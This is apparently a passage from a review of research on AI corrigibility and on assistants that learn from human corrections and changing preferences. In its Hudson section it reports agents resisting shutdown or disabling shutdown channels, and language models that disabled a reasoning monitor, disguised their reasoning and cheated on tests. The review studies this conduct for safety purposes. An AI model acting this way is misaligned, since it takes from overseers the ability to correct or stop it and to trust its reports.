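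Yudkowsky also argued that nobody knows how to give a modern AI system this kind of uncertainty, because developers train such systems on examples and rewards rather than writing their goals directly. Russell answered that future systems might combine trained networks with parts that people can program. Researchers have since trained an assistance-game agent to help people build in Minecraft.

### Accepting updates without uncertainty

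In the off-switch game, the machine already tries to do what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) looks for a method that would also work on a machine with the wrong goal. The method turns almost any goal into one that gives the machine no reason to resist updates, including shutdown.

In Hudson's example, a machine has to reach a target on a grid. On the way, it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the machine can refuse a request, it goes straight to the target and refuses. If the designer bans refusals, it takes a detour to press the button first. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it may wait on the tile for a request.

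The transformation has three parts. The machine first gets an option to refuse any update at no cost, so it gains nothing by going out of its way to prevent one. Next, it predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates, and receives this prediction as its reward whether or not it actually refuses. Finally, it gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is therefore:

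*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a* while refusing) + δ if it accepts updates

*Q* is the predicted long-term value under the original goal. The machine receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it cares only about this immediate reward, so what happens to it afterwards makes no difference. To see how this works, suppose that reaching the target directly is worth 10, that the detour reduces this to 9, that a request comes 90% of the time, and that δ is 1:

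| What the machine does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly and refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes directly and accepts requests | 1 | 11 |
| Presses the button first and would refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first and would accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the machine goes directly and refuses. If it had to accept, it would press the button, since 9 is better than 1. After the transformation, its best choice is to go directly and accept.

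Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include keeping the machine's goal unchanged. Until a request comes, the machine performs as well as it would have under the original goal, as long as nothing else in the world responds to the change in its goal. The machine also accepts interruptions partway through an action. An extended version discourages it from building other machines that resist updates, but assumes that the designer can list the actions that would create them.

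The method has done well in simple tests. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times in a version of the grid with one approved channel for shutdown requests. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in another. Requests came 90% of the time, so these rates were about as high as possible. No other type accepted shutdown in more than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse disabled the approved channel in 63% and 80% of runs, as expected from the example.

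The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, though. One rival type of agent earned 128 points for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target, so accepting was its best strategy, yet it accepted in only 9% of runs. All the agents had first practised on examples in which they refused shutdown, and this one seems to have kept the habit. In a second test, in which agents picked fruit and could receive a new goal, a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation. The reward's main drawback was that agents sometimes ignored nearby fruit to go and get updated.

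Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intent to cheat. When they were instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt instead gave them the transformed version of the same goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

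The models still cheated in about 90% of cases. Hudson intended this, because the transformation makes a machine accept correction and leaves the rest of its goal alone. A takeaway assistant with a transformed goal would keep ordering curry every Friday, but it would let its user cancel the order or change the goal. It would not have to understand why she wanted to. Accepting correction in this way is much narrower than Christiano's notion of corrigibility, which includes helping people notice that something is wrong.

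The language model test changed only the prompt, so it may show how well the models follow an unusual instruction more than what goals they have. Hudson expects that training models on transformed goals would have a more robust effect, but has not tested this. Even with a transformed goal, a machine can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block a shutdown request by accident. If it loses nothing by disabling the channel for shutdown requests, the transformation does not clearly discourage it from doing so. Whoever controls that channel could also replace a good goal with a bad one.

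In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds deference directly into a machine by giving it five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and the user's task last. Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in the one-round off-switch game even when the human and the machine have different information, the case in which Garber and colleagues found that deference could fail. The proof applies to a machine that already has these priorities, and training one to have them is a separate problem.

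*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that a machine's only overriding goal should be for people to have the power to guide and correct it. The machine would then protect itself only to remain useful to them. Defining this goal precisely has proved difficult. Harms later found that his own mathematical definition would have rewarded a machine for ruining the world, and he advised others to treat that definition as a cautionary tale.

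## A Minecraft building assistant trained to cooperate

In the off-switch game, the machine considers one action and has one number to learn about. A household assistant would take thousands of actions for someone whose goal has many parts. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much longer assistance game, helping a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game where players place and break blocks. The person follows a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. The two can't talk, so the assistant has only the blocks and the person's actions to go on.

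The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each one is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. This allows more than 10<sup>400</sup> designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players share one reward. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it farther away. Some help, such as digging out a foundation the person has already outlined, requires little knowledge of the design, while other help, such as adding the final decorations, requires a lot.

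### How the assistant chooses an action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant does not know what the person will do next or which blocks belong in the house, so it uses a neural network to predict both. The network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

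- the probability of each kind of block at every position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- a first guess at which of its own actions are worth trying
- an estimate of the reward still to come

The assistant then uses these outputs to search through possible futures:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations.
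2. It draws an action for the person at random, according to the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out where the blocks would end up, and averages the reward over the designs that are still possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before. It then estimates the remaining reward and updates its scores for the actions that led there.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the action it tried most often. If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. The assistant therefore gains from placing a block immediately only if it is more than 50% sure.

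During training, the assistant plays with a simulated partner, and the network learns by comparing its predictions with the real blueprint and the partner's moves. The search mainly helped the network learn. The trained assistant did just as well when it followed the network's first guess without searching.

### Walls one block too high

In a video from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the rest. It does this because it predicts the design and acts on that prediction, without a programmed rule for corrections.

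As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the top row of stone belongs in the house. Breaking a block that has probability *p* of belonging is worth 1 − 2*p*, so breaking one from this row is worth −0.6 on average. Then the person breaks one. If people break a given block 20% of the time when it is wrong but only 1% of the time when it is right, the odds that the row belongs fall from 4:1 to 1:5. The probability is now about 17%, and breaking each remaining block is worth about +0.67. One broken block can change the assistant's estimate for the whole row because the tops of walls are usually level, which the network can learn from the houses it trains on.

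A system that only predicts the person's next move might do nothing here. If ten wrong blocks remain and she is equally likely to break any of them next, no single move has a probability above 10%, even though each block is 83% likely to be wrong. An accurate predictor of her moves would also reproduce her slips. Correctly predicting the block she was about to place would save her one action at most, while a good helper might be working on the other side of the house.

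Imitating a skilled human helper has a different weakness. An expert rarely builds the walls too high, so recordings of experts contain few examples of what to do after making that mistake.

### Comparisons with other training methods

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts behaviour according to reward without planning ahead. It is *model-free*, meaning that it does not learn to predict how its surroundings will respond. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the design, but an assistant trained with it hardly helped when the design was hidden. It was hard to learn which actions helped, because the shared reward also depended on the partner's actions and even a sensible guess about a block was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the assistant mostly learned that placing and breaking blocks tended to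 lose points, so it did almost nothing.

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own actions, plus encouragement to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

They also trained two assistants by imitation. The first predicted the person's next action without seeing the blueprint and acted when confident, like a code autocomplete tool. The second started from the first and learned to copy an expert human helper, which resembles the supervised stage of training a chat assistant.

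| Assistant | Blocks the simulated partner placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *First simulated partner* | | |
| None | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| *Second simulated partner* | | |
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the next action | 240 | 2% |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

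The comparison with the second imitator is less conclusive than it looks, because that imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. More recordings might have narrowed the gap. There was also no comparison with full reinforcement learning from human feedback. More than half of a helper's actions in this game are movements, and a human rater would struggle to judge whether a step left was better than a step up.

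Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and made eight models of how people play, to serve as simulated partners for training assistants. Models that only pursued the reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Models that imitated the recordings were best at predicting people's next actions, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning were slightly worse at predicting individual actions but completed houses at about the speed of real people, and training with them produced the best assistants.

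### The study with real players

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first was for practice. They did the other four in random order, working alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a human expert. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

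Participants were impressed that the assistant would remove several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two themselves. This is better evidence than the video alone, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how often a correction led the assistant to the right conclusion.

The experiment covers one fairly convenient kind of task. Houses have regular shapes, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. The person knows exactly what she wants because she can see the blueprint, which never changes. During training, the program also has access to the blueprint and can score every action against it, but no such blueprint exists for a holiday or a household budget.

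Without that regularity, the problem can be much harder. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game and gives efficient algorithms whose guaranteed performance approaches about 63% of the best achievable result. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems thought to be hard.

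Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask questions early. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, and the assistant would gain from finding bugs that the user had missed. They have not tried this, and its success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real ones.

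*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes a different approach to programming help that doesn't require inferring the user's goal. It uses a language model's uncertainty about what comes next in a program to find the points where the programmer has a real decision to make, then trains the assistant to help the programmer reach them.

### When a correction can't get through

The Minecraft assistant treats a correction as evidence about the goal. How much it learns from the correction depends on how sure it was beforehand and on what it assumes about people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small block-building game to show that a robot can be impossible to correct even though it updates its beliefs properly.

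Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Design A needs both new blocks at the side. Design B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants B.

If she puts her block at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its probability for A rises from 20% to 33%. B is still more likely by its estimate, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes B, so she has no move that prevents this. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants B.

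The robot can fix this by treating her move as a message. If she wanted B, she could put her block on top, which would leave the robot in no doubt, and she would lose nothing by doing so. A block at the side therefore suggests she wants A. In the idealised case where she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of A, however sure it was of B before.

This requires the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Earlier researchers warned that such a robot could be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, for instance if someone who wanted B put her block at the side without thinking. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control. They tested the method only in calculations with two designs and no human participants. Their game also doesn't let people break a wrong block, which is the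 most obvious remedy and was available to the Minecraft players.

### Pushing a robot arm

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm carrying a coffee mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it fell. A person pushes the arm down. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm would yield and then return to its original path when she let go. She would have to keep pushing until the mug reached the table.

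Their robot instead treats the push as evidence that its reward function is wrong. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and the arm's speed. When someone pushes, it first estimates the path she intended by smoothly bending the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

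Here θ is the list of weights, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the mug's height adds up to 40 along the planned path and 30 along the intended one. With α at 0.02, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The robot then replans with the new weights and keeps the mug lower for the rest of the trip.

Ten people tried both kinds of robot on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. With the robot that learned, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot did the tasks better. On average, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the robot that returned to its old path. But they did not find it easier to predict. One participant said that if pushed hard enough, it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do things correctly.

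The researchers had to specify in advance which features might matter. If they had left out the distance to the laptop, pushing the robot could not have taught it to take laptops into account. They also chose the goals and showed them to the participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds.

Real pushes are imprecise as well. Someone who pushes a cup down may tilt it by accident, and a robot that learned from every part of the push would infer that the tilt was intended. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) developed the method further to reduce this kind of unintended learning.

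### When people correct and how they correct

Bajcsy and colleagues' robot learns from the direction of a push, but the timing of a push may also be informative. If a person lets a robot arm move for five seconds and then grabs it, the first four seconds of movement were probably acceptable. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that when a correction had only just begun, its timing helped a model infer where the person wanted the arm to go. Timing added little once the model knew where the person had let go of the arm.

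Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied this further with 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their method turns each correction into comparisons between pairs of moments. To learn from how people correct, they assume each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the robot's planned path. To learn from when people correct, they assume the robot's behaviour got steadily worse, from the person's point of view, until the person stepped in. They then train a neural network to score behaviour to fit these comparisons.

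Wang and Fitzgerald tested the scores on two tasks: inferring where the person wanted the arm to go, and forecasting how many seconds remained before she would intervene. These are results from the stage at which they selected the models, and lower numbers are better:

| What the model learned from | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| How people corrected | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
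| When they corrected | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

(The error in the middle column measures how far the model's probabilities for possible goals were from a target centred on the true goal.)

In the final comparison, a model that learned from both the timing and the manner of corrections had the lowest error on goals and came a close second on forecasting. It worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that timing and manner carry complementary information. The results only partly support this, because the combined model was significantly better than the manner-only model at forecasting but not significantly better than the timing-only model on either task.

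The two tasks also require different abilities. A robot that perfectly predicted when its user would intervene might still be unable to infer where she wanted the cup. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so we don't know whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### Users who have not formed a preference yet

A person can correct an assistant only if she can tell that it is wrong. The Minecraft players could compare the walls with a blueprint, but someone buying her first hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths or that tread depth affects where she can walk safely. If she doesn't know about tread depth, she can't answer a question about it, and she won't object when an assistant recommends the wrong depth.

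*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model plays a shopper who starts out aware of only some of her preferences. The assistant can help her form the rest in three ways. For some features, such as price, it only has to ask. For others, it has to show her examples, because she knows what she likes when she sees it. For a third group, it has to explain something, such as how two fabrics differ.

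They tested this idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation.

In CoShop, the assistant talks to the simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. The pair succeeds if she picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. Saracay and colleagues tested five models with 100 shoppers in each of three areas:

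| Model | Fashion | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time, compared with an average of 27.6% in the conversations, so poor searching does not explain these scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when shoppers could form every preference just by being asked, but under 28% when they needed examples or explanations for some features.

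The models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered technical explanations, even though their instructions summarised the theory behind the three kinds of feature. They described their examples incompletely and tended to repeat features the shopper already knew. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said clearly, and it ended 37% of conversations after two turns. Some final reports left out or misstated features, so a shopper could overlook the right item even when it was on the list.

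When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average score rose from 36% to 46%. In another test, they gave the shoppers complete reports and fully formed preferences. The shoppers picked the right item more often than the assistants had ranked it first, so an informed user could correct the assistant's judgement.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how little some users know. It uses purchase records to determine which features need explaining, and by this method all 100 book buyers needed an explanation to form a preference about the author, even though most readers could name a writer they like. The program that interpreted the assistants' messages also identified the subject of their questions correctly only 74% of the time, and more capable models have appeared since.

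In other ways, the simulated shoppers are easier to help than real people. A single example or explanation is always enough for them, and they never forget a preference or change their minds. *AcCoRD* (2026), a newer benchmark in which users' preferences can change during a task, points out that earlier interactive tests also kept preferences fixed.

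## HorizonBench: do assistants notice when a user's preferences have changed?

Unlike CoShop's simulated shoppers, real people change their minds, often without saying so. Someone who told a chat assistant in March that she enjoys long, exploratory conversations may want short answers by June because she has a new job. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such changes. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant.

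One of these users likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant asks questions that help her reach her own answer. Then she becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks she can apply. She tells the assistant about the new job, but not about the change in how she wants to talk. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that responds with more questions remembers her old preference correctly but gives her the wrong kind of answer. This is a *belief-update failure*, in which the assistant answers according to a preference the user used to hold, even after evidence that it has changed.

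### Building the questions

Real chat logs don't record what the user wanted at each moment, so researchers can't be sure which answer is right. Li and colleagues therefore start with the preferences and generate the conversations from them. Their program keeps a hidden record of each simulated user's preferences and how those preferences depend on each other. It also generates life events, some of which change several preferences at once. Language models write the conversations the user might have.

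For each question, a model reads the user's history, which averages 163,000 tokens (about 400 pages), and picks which of five replies best suits the user now. About 59% of the questions are about a preference that has changed, and one of the wrong replies generally matches the old preference. The rest are about preferences that stayed the same.

In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia goes through a break-up in September and finds stories and imagery comforting. That autumn her restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award and she announces that she is running for city council. According to the hidden record, her campaign leads her to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate in December, she asks the assistant for "a confidence jolt". The reply that matches her old preference describes her walking through the old city at dawn like the hero of a film, while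 the correct one gives her three steps for the debate. The remaining replies offer questions, quick tips and sympathy.

### How often events change what people want

To make the simulated changes more realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 preferences, such as how much they liked competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences related to it. The published data contain 83,024 ratings.

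The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if, two weeks later, two to five of the six related ratings had moved by at least three points. This happened for 17.5% of the 470 events they analysed. With a two-point threshold, the figure would have been 45.7%.

By the stricter measure, fewer than one in five events shifted people's preferences. When one did, only 2.6 of the six ratings moved that far on average. An assistant that kept acting on the old preference after an ordinary event would therefore usually be right, but it would get most of the benchmark's questions wrong.

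The comparison is rough, because the events participants planned were probably smaller than becoming a chief executive. The 17.5% also includes changes that would have happened without the event. And 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not be typical.

### What the models got wrong

The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on questions about changed preferences than on questions about unchanged ones, though the average difference was small (25.1% versus 27.9%).

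Each question has four wrong replies, one of which is outdated. If a model's errors were spread evenly, 25% of them would be the outdated reply. The share was higher for all 25 models, with an average of 29.2% and a maximum of 37.8%.

These models are no longer the newest, but Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 200 questions about changed preferences. First, the models read the full history. Then they read only the relevant conversations: those showing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones showing the new preference. In a third version, the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference. Finally, each model took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from its notes.

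| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

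Adding a sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. To check that the sentence's content mattered, the researchers replaced it with one about clearing out an email inbox. The inbox sentence barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by nearly five points. The evidence that plainly stating the change helps is therefore strong for GPT-6 Astra and weaker for Gemini 4 Argon.

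In another test, the researchers rewrote the conversations of 120 users so that the users stated their preferences plainly throughout. The 25 models' average score rose only from 27.0% to 27.9%. The rewriting made both the old and the new preferences clearer, so models still had to work out which was current.

### Forgetting and failing to update

Suppose the assistant answers the chief executive's question with quick tips, which she has never asked for. It may have forgotten everything she said about how she likes to talk. If it answers with Socratic questions instead, it has probably remembered her old preference and failed to update it. Including a reply that matches the old preference helps researchers distinguish these two failures, which call for different remedies.

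Forgetting does not explain the results of the two newest models, because they did no better with about 5,000 tokens of relevant conversation than with the full history. With the full history, they also chose the outdated reply far more often than if their errors had been evenly spread. It made up 41% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

Tools that search the history didn't help either. They typically pick out the ten messages that best match the current conversation and show the model only those. With such tools, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 42%. A message about becoming chief executive doesn't look relevant to a question about being respected or liked, and it doesn't mention Socratic discussion. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly below the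 22.1% expected from picking messages at random.

Mem0, a tool that uses a language model to extract memories from conversations as they happen, left GPT-4.1's score almost unchanged (19.9% against 19.3%). The notes the two newest models took were less useful than the conversations themselves, even though the researchers had told the models to record any preference that changed.

Failing to update still explains only a small part of the low scores, because the 25 models averaged 27.9% even on preferences that had not changed.

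### How much the benchmark can show

The benchmark is difficult partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave 45,006 candidate questions to five language models without the full history and kept only those that all five got wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favoured questions whose correct reply looks unappealing at first, so a model can score below the guessing rate. When they required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, but models that answered wrongly still chose the outdated reply more often than chance would predict.

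The choice of model that wrote the conversations matters more for the main finding. Three models each generated 120 of the users, and the results differed:

| Model that generated the users | Share of errors that were outdated replies | Drop in accuracy on changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

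Almost all of the excess over 25% comes from the users that o3 generated. The drop in accuracy is more consistent but small. The 25% reference also assumes that the wrong replies are equally likely to be chosen. The user has shown a liking for the old style and perhaps never for the other three, so a model with only a vague memory of her might choose it more often.

A life event may also leave the user's new preference unclear, although people can usually infer it. For each of 60 questions, three people read the old preference and the conversation about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended preference for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did so for 70%.

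The replies sometimes express the intended preference poorly. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read replies one at a time, each identified the intended style for about 82% of them. An earlier version of the paper printed a different "correct" reply for the restaurant owner, which told her to picture the Liberty Bell and contained no steps. If the two kinds of flaw are independent, about 71% of the questions have both a preference that can be inferred and a correct reply that expresses it clearly.

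These flaws can't explain all of the results, though. On the 42 questions where all three people agreed, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 33%.

The restaurant owner might reasonably want plans for her campaign but a rousing story the night before a debate. A human adviser who was unsure could ask her, but the models had to pick one of five prewritten replies.

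### Acting on a preference that may be out of date

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) lets models write their own replies, including questions. In the paper's example, a user says that she prefers savoury food. That preference becomes uncertain when she later mentions exploring the local bakeries, and it is revised when she eventually says that she has come to enjoy something sweet.

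The researchers asked people which kind of reply they preferred at each stage. When a preference was established, 90% wanted the assistant simply to act on it, but only 6% did once it had been revised. The rest were split fairly evenly among replies that acknowledged the change, checked whether the old preference still held, asked an open question, or offered several options.

Eight models then took two versions of the test. When they chose between ready-made replies to a user with a revised preference, they picked an acceptable one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote their own replies, only 48% were acceptable. Four of the five kinds of reply counted as acceptable in this version, so choosing a kind at random would have scored 80%. The models did worse because they mainly acted on the old preference in about half of their replies.

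The models could write the other kinds of reply, and did so 95% of the time when Dey and colleagues told them which kind to use. A similar gap appears in tests where models recognise someone's mental state but do not use it.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. Examples made the models slightly more careful about revised preferences, but also more hesitant about established ones. Training worked better when the researchers rewarded four smaller models for internally preparing the kind of reply that people wanted at that stage. This raised the share of acceptable replies across all three stages from 48% to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

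Here, "revised" refers only to the period after a preference has changed and before the user states the new one, so these results do not show how models respond to an explicit correction.

### When the user objects

Users often correct an assistant by complaining about what it did. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it may send a message without asking. They based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and disguised them so that models could not rely on knowing the shows. In 99 sessions over four months, the users reacted to what the assistant did but never named the setting they wanted. Each user changed a preference five times, each time because of a bad experience. For example, someone whose assistant sent a message too early might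 want it to ask first from then on.

HorizonBench then tested whether the assistant chose the right setting. It also counted how often the assistant was right both before and after a preference changed. An assistant that always made the same choice would score zero on the second measure.

| What the assistant had to go on | Right setting | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% |
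| MemOS | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 14.2% |
| Search of past messages | 49.9% | 15.0% |
| A notes file that it reads in full | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| The correct setting, given directly | 99.0% | 98.3% |

Random choices would get 45.2% of the settings right, so three of the four memory systems were barely useful. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four systems had stored the objection, but only the notes file supplied it to the model later. With the other three, the assistant again chose to contact the user unprompted. Those three search for memories related to the current task, and an old complaint about reminders may have little in common with that task.

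The notes file caused a different problem. In a personal conversation, one user asked the assistant to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant usually followed it in work conversations too, where the user wanted everything in a single reply.

Assistants did not always follow the right setting, even when they had been told it. One model correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. For the five hardest settings, only 60% of replies met the researchers' standard after a correct choice, compared with 95% for the others. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a similar "access–compliance gap" in coding agents, which may repeat behaviour that a user has corrected even when they have the feedback. Its method turns corrections into rules with stated conditions and exceptions, and agents using it repeated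 far fewer mistakes on later tasks.

### Correcting what an assistant has stored

An assistant's notes may keep affecting its answers after a user corrects it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that go along with a user's claim and save it in their notes, where it can affect later conversations. Telling the agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. In the main test, two messages asking for an edit reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% with one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% with another, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A user who asked for an edit and then saw better answers could easily assume that the claim was gone.

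Memory tools sometimes store preferences the user never had. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests what these tools record after an assistant proposes an arrangement, such as always registering the user for in-person sessions. Of the memories that one tool, LangMem, kept after a user tacitly accepted a proposal, 79% described it as a general preference. When the user had not taken up the proposal at all, 77% did. The user would have to find such an entry before she could correct it.

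People who use AI companions notice outdated memories too. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant's companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. Another participant was role-playing a student whose grades had improved over about two fictional years, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. A third was tired of being treated as introverted in every situation, but said explicit corrections could help.

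### Nineteen people and a companion that forgot corrections

The most direct evidence from real users comes from *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which studied an AI companion for everyday emotional support. Nineteen people used it for 14 days, completing 1,093 sessions. They described something that had happened and rated how they felt, while the system made its own estimate of their feelings, which they never saw. After a short conversation that included some advice, they rated how well the companion had understood them. If the rating was 4 or lower out of 7, the system asked them to correct it.

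On average, PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant participants felt were off by about 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. But participants did not feel noticeably better understood when the estimates were more accurate. They said they felt understood when the companion asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Their corrections were often about context, memory or the kind of support they wanted, rather than the name of an emotion.

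In interviews afterwards, six participants said the companion had taken their feedback into account. One noticed that its language became calmer after she told it that it was exaggerating her emotions. But nine said that their corrections did not last or that they had stopped correcting it. Quan and colleagues do not report how many of the nine had stopped.

The design of PAIR's memory may explain some of this. After each evening session, a language model condensed the information about the user into a summary of at most 150 words. The summary could include up to three recurring themes, the two most recent corrections, the results of earlier advice and one line about each of the previous four days. A third correction would therefore replace the first, even if the first still applied. A correction made in the morning might also be unavailable in a conversation that afternoon, because the summary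 was updated only in the evening. One participant said she had to "list it all over again" after an earlier conversation on the same day.

The researchers did not test other memory designs, so the cause remains uncertain. They recommend letting users inspect, correct and delete what such a system remembers. Developers would also need to find out why users stop making corrections, because the logs look the same whether users are satisfied or have given up.

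## Tests that separate predicting a person from acting on the prediction

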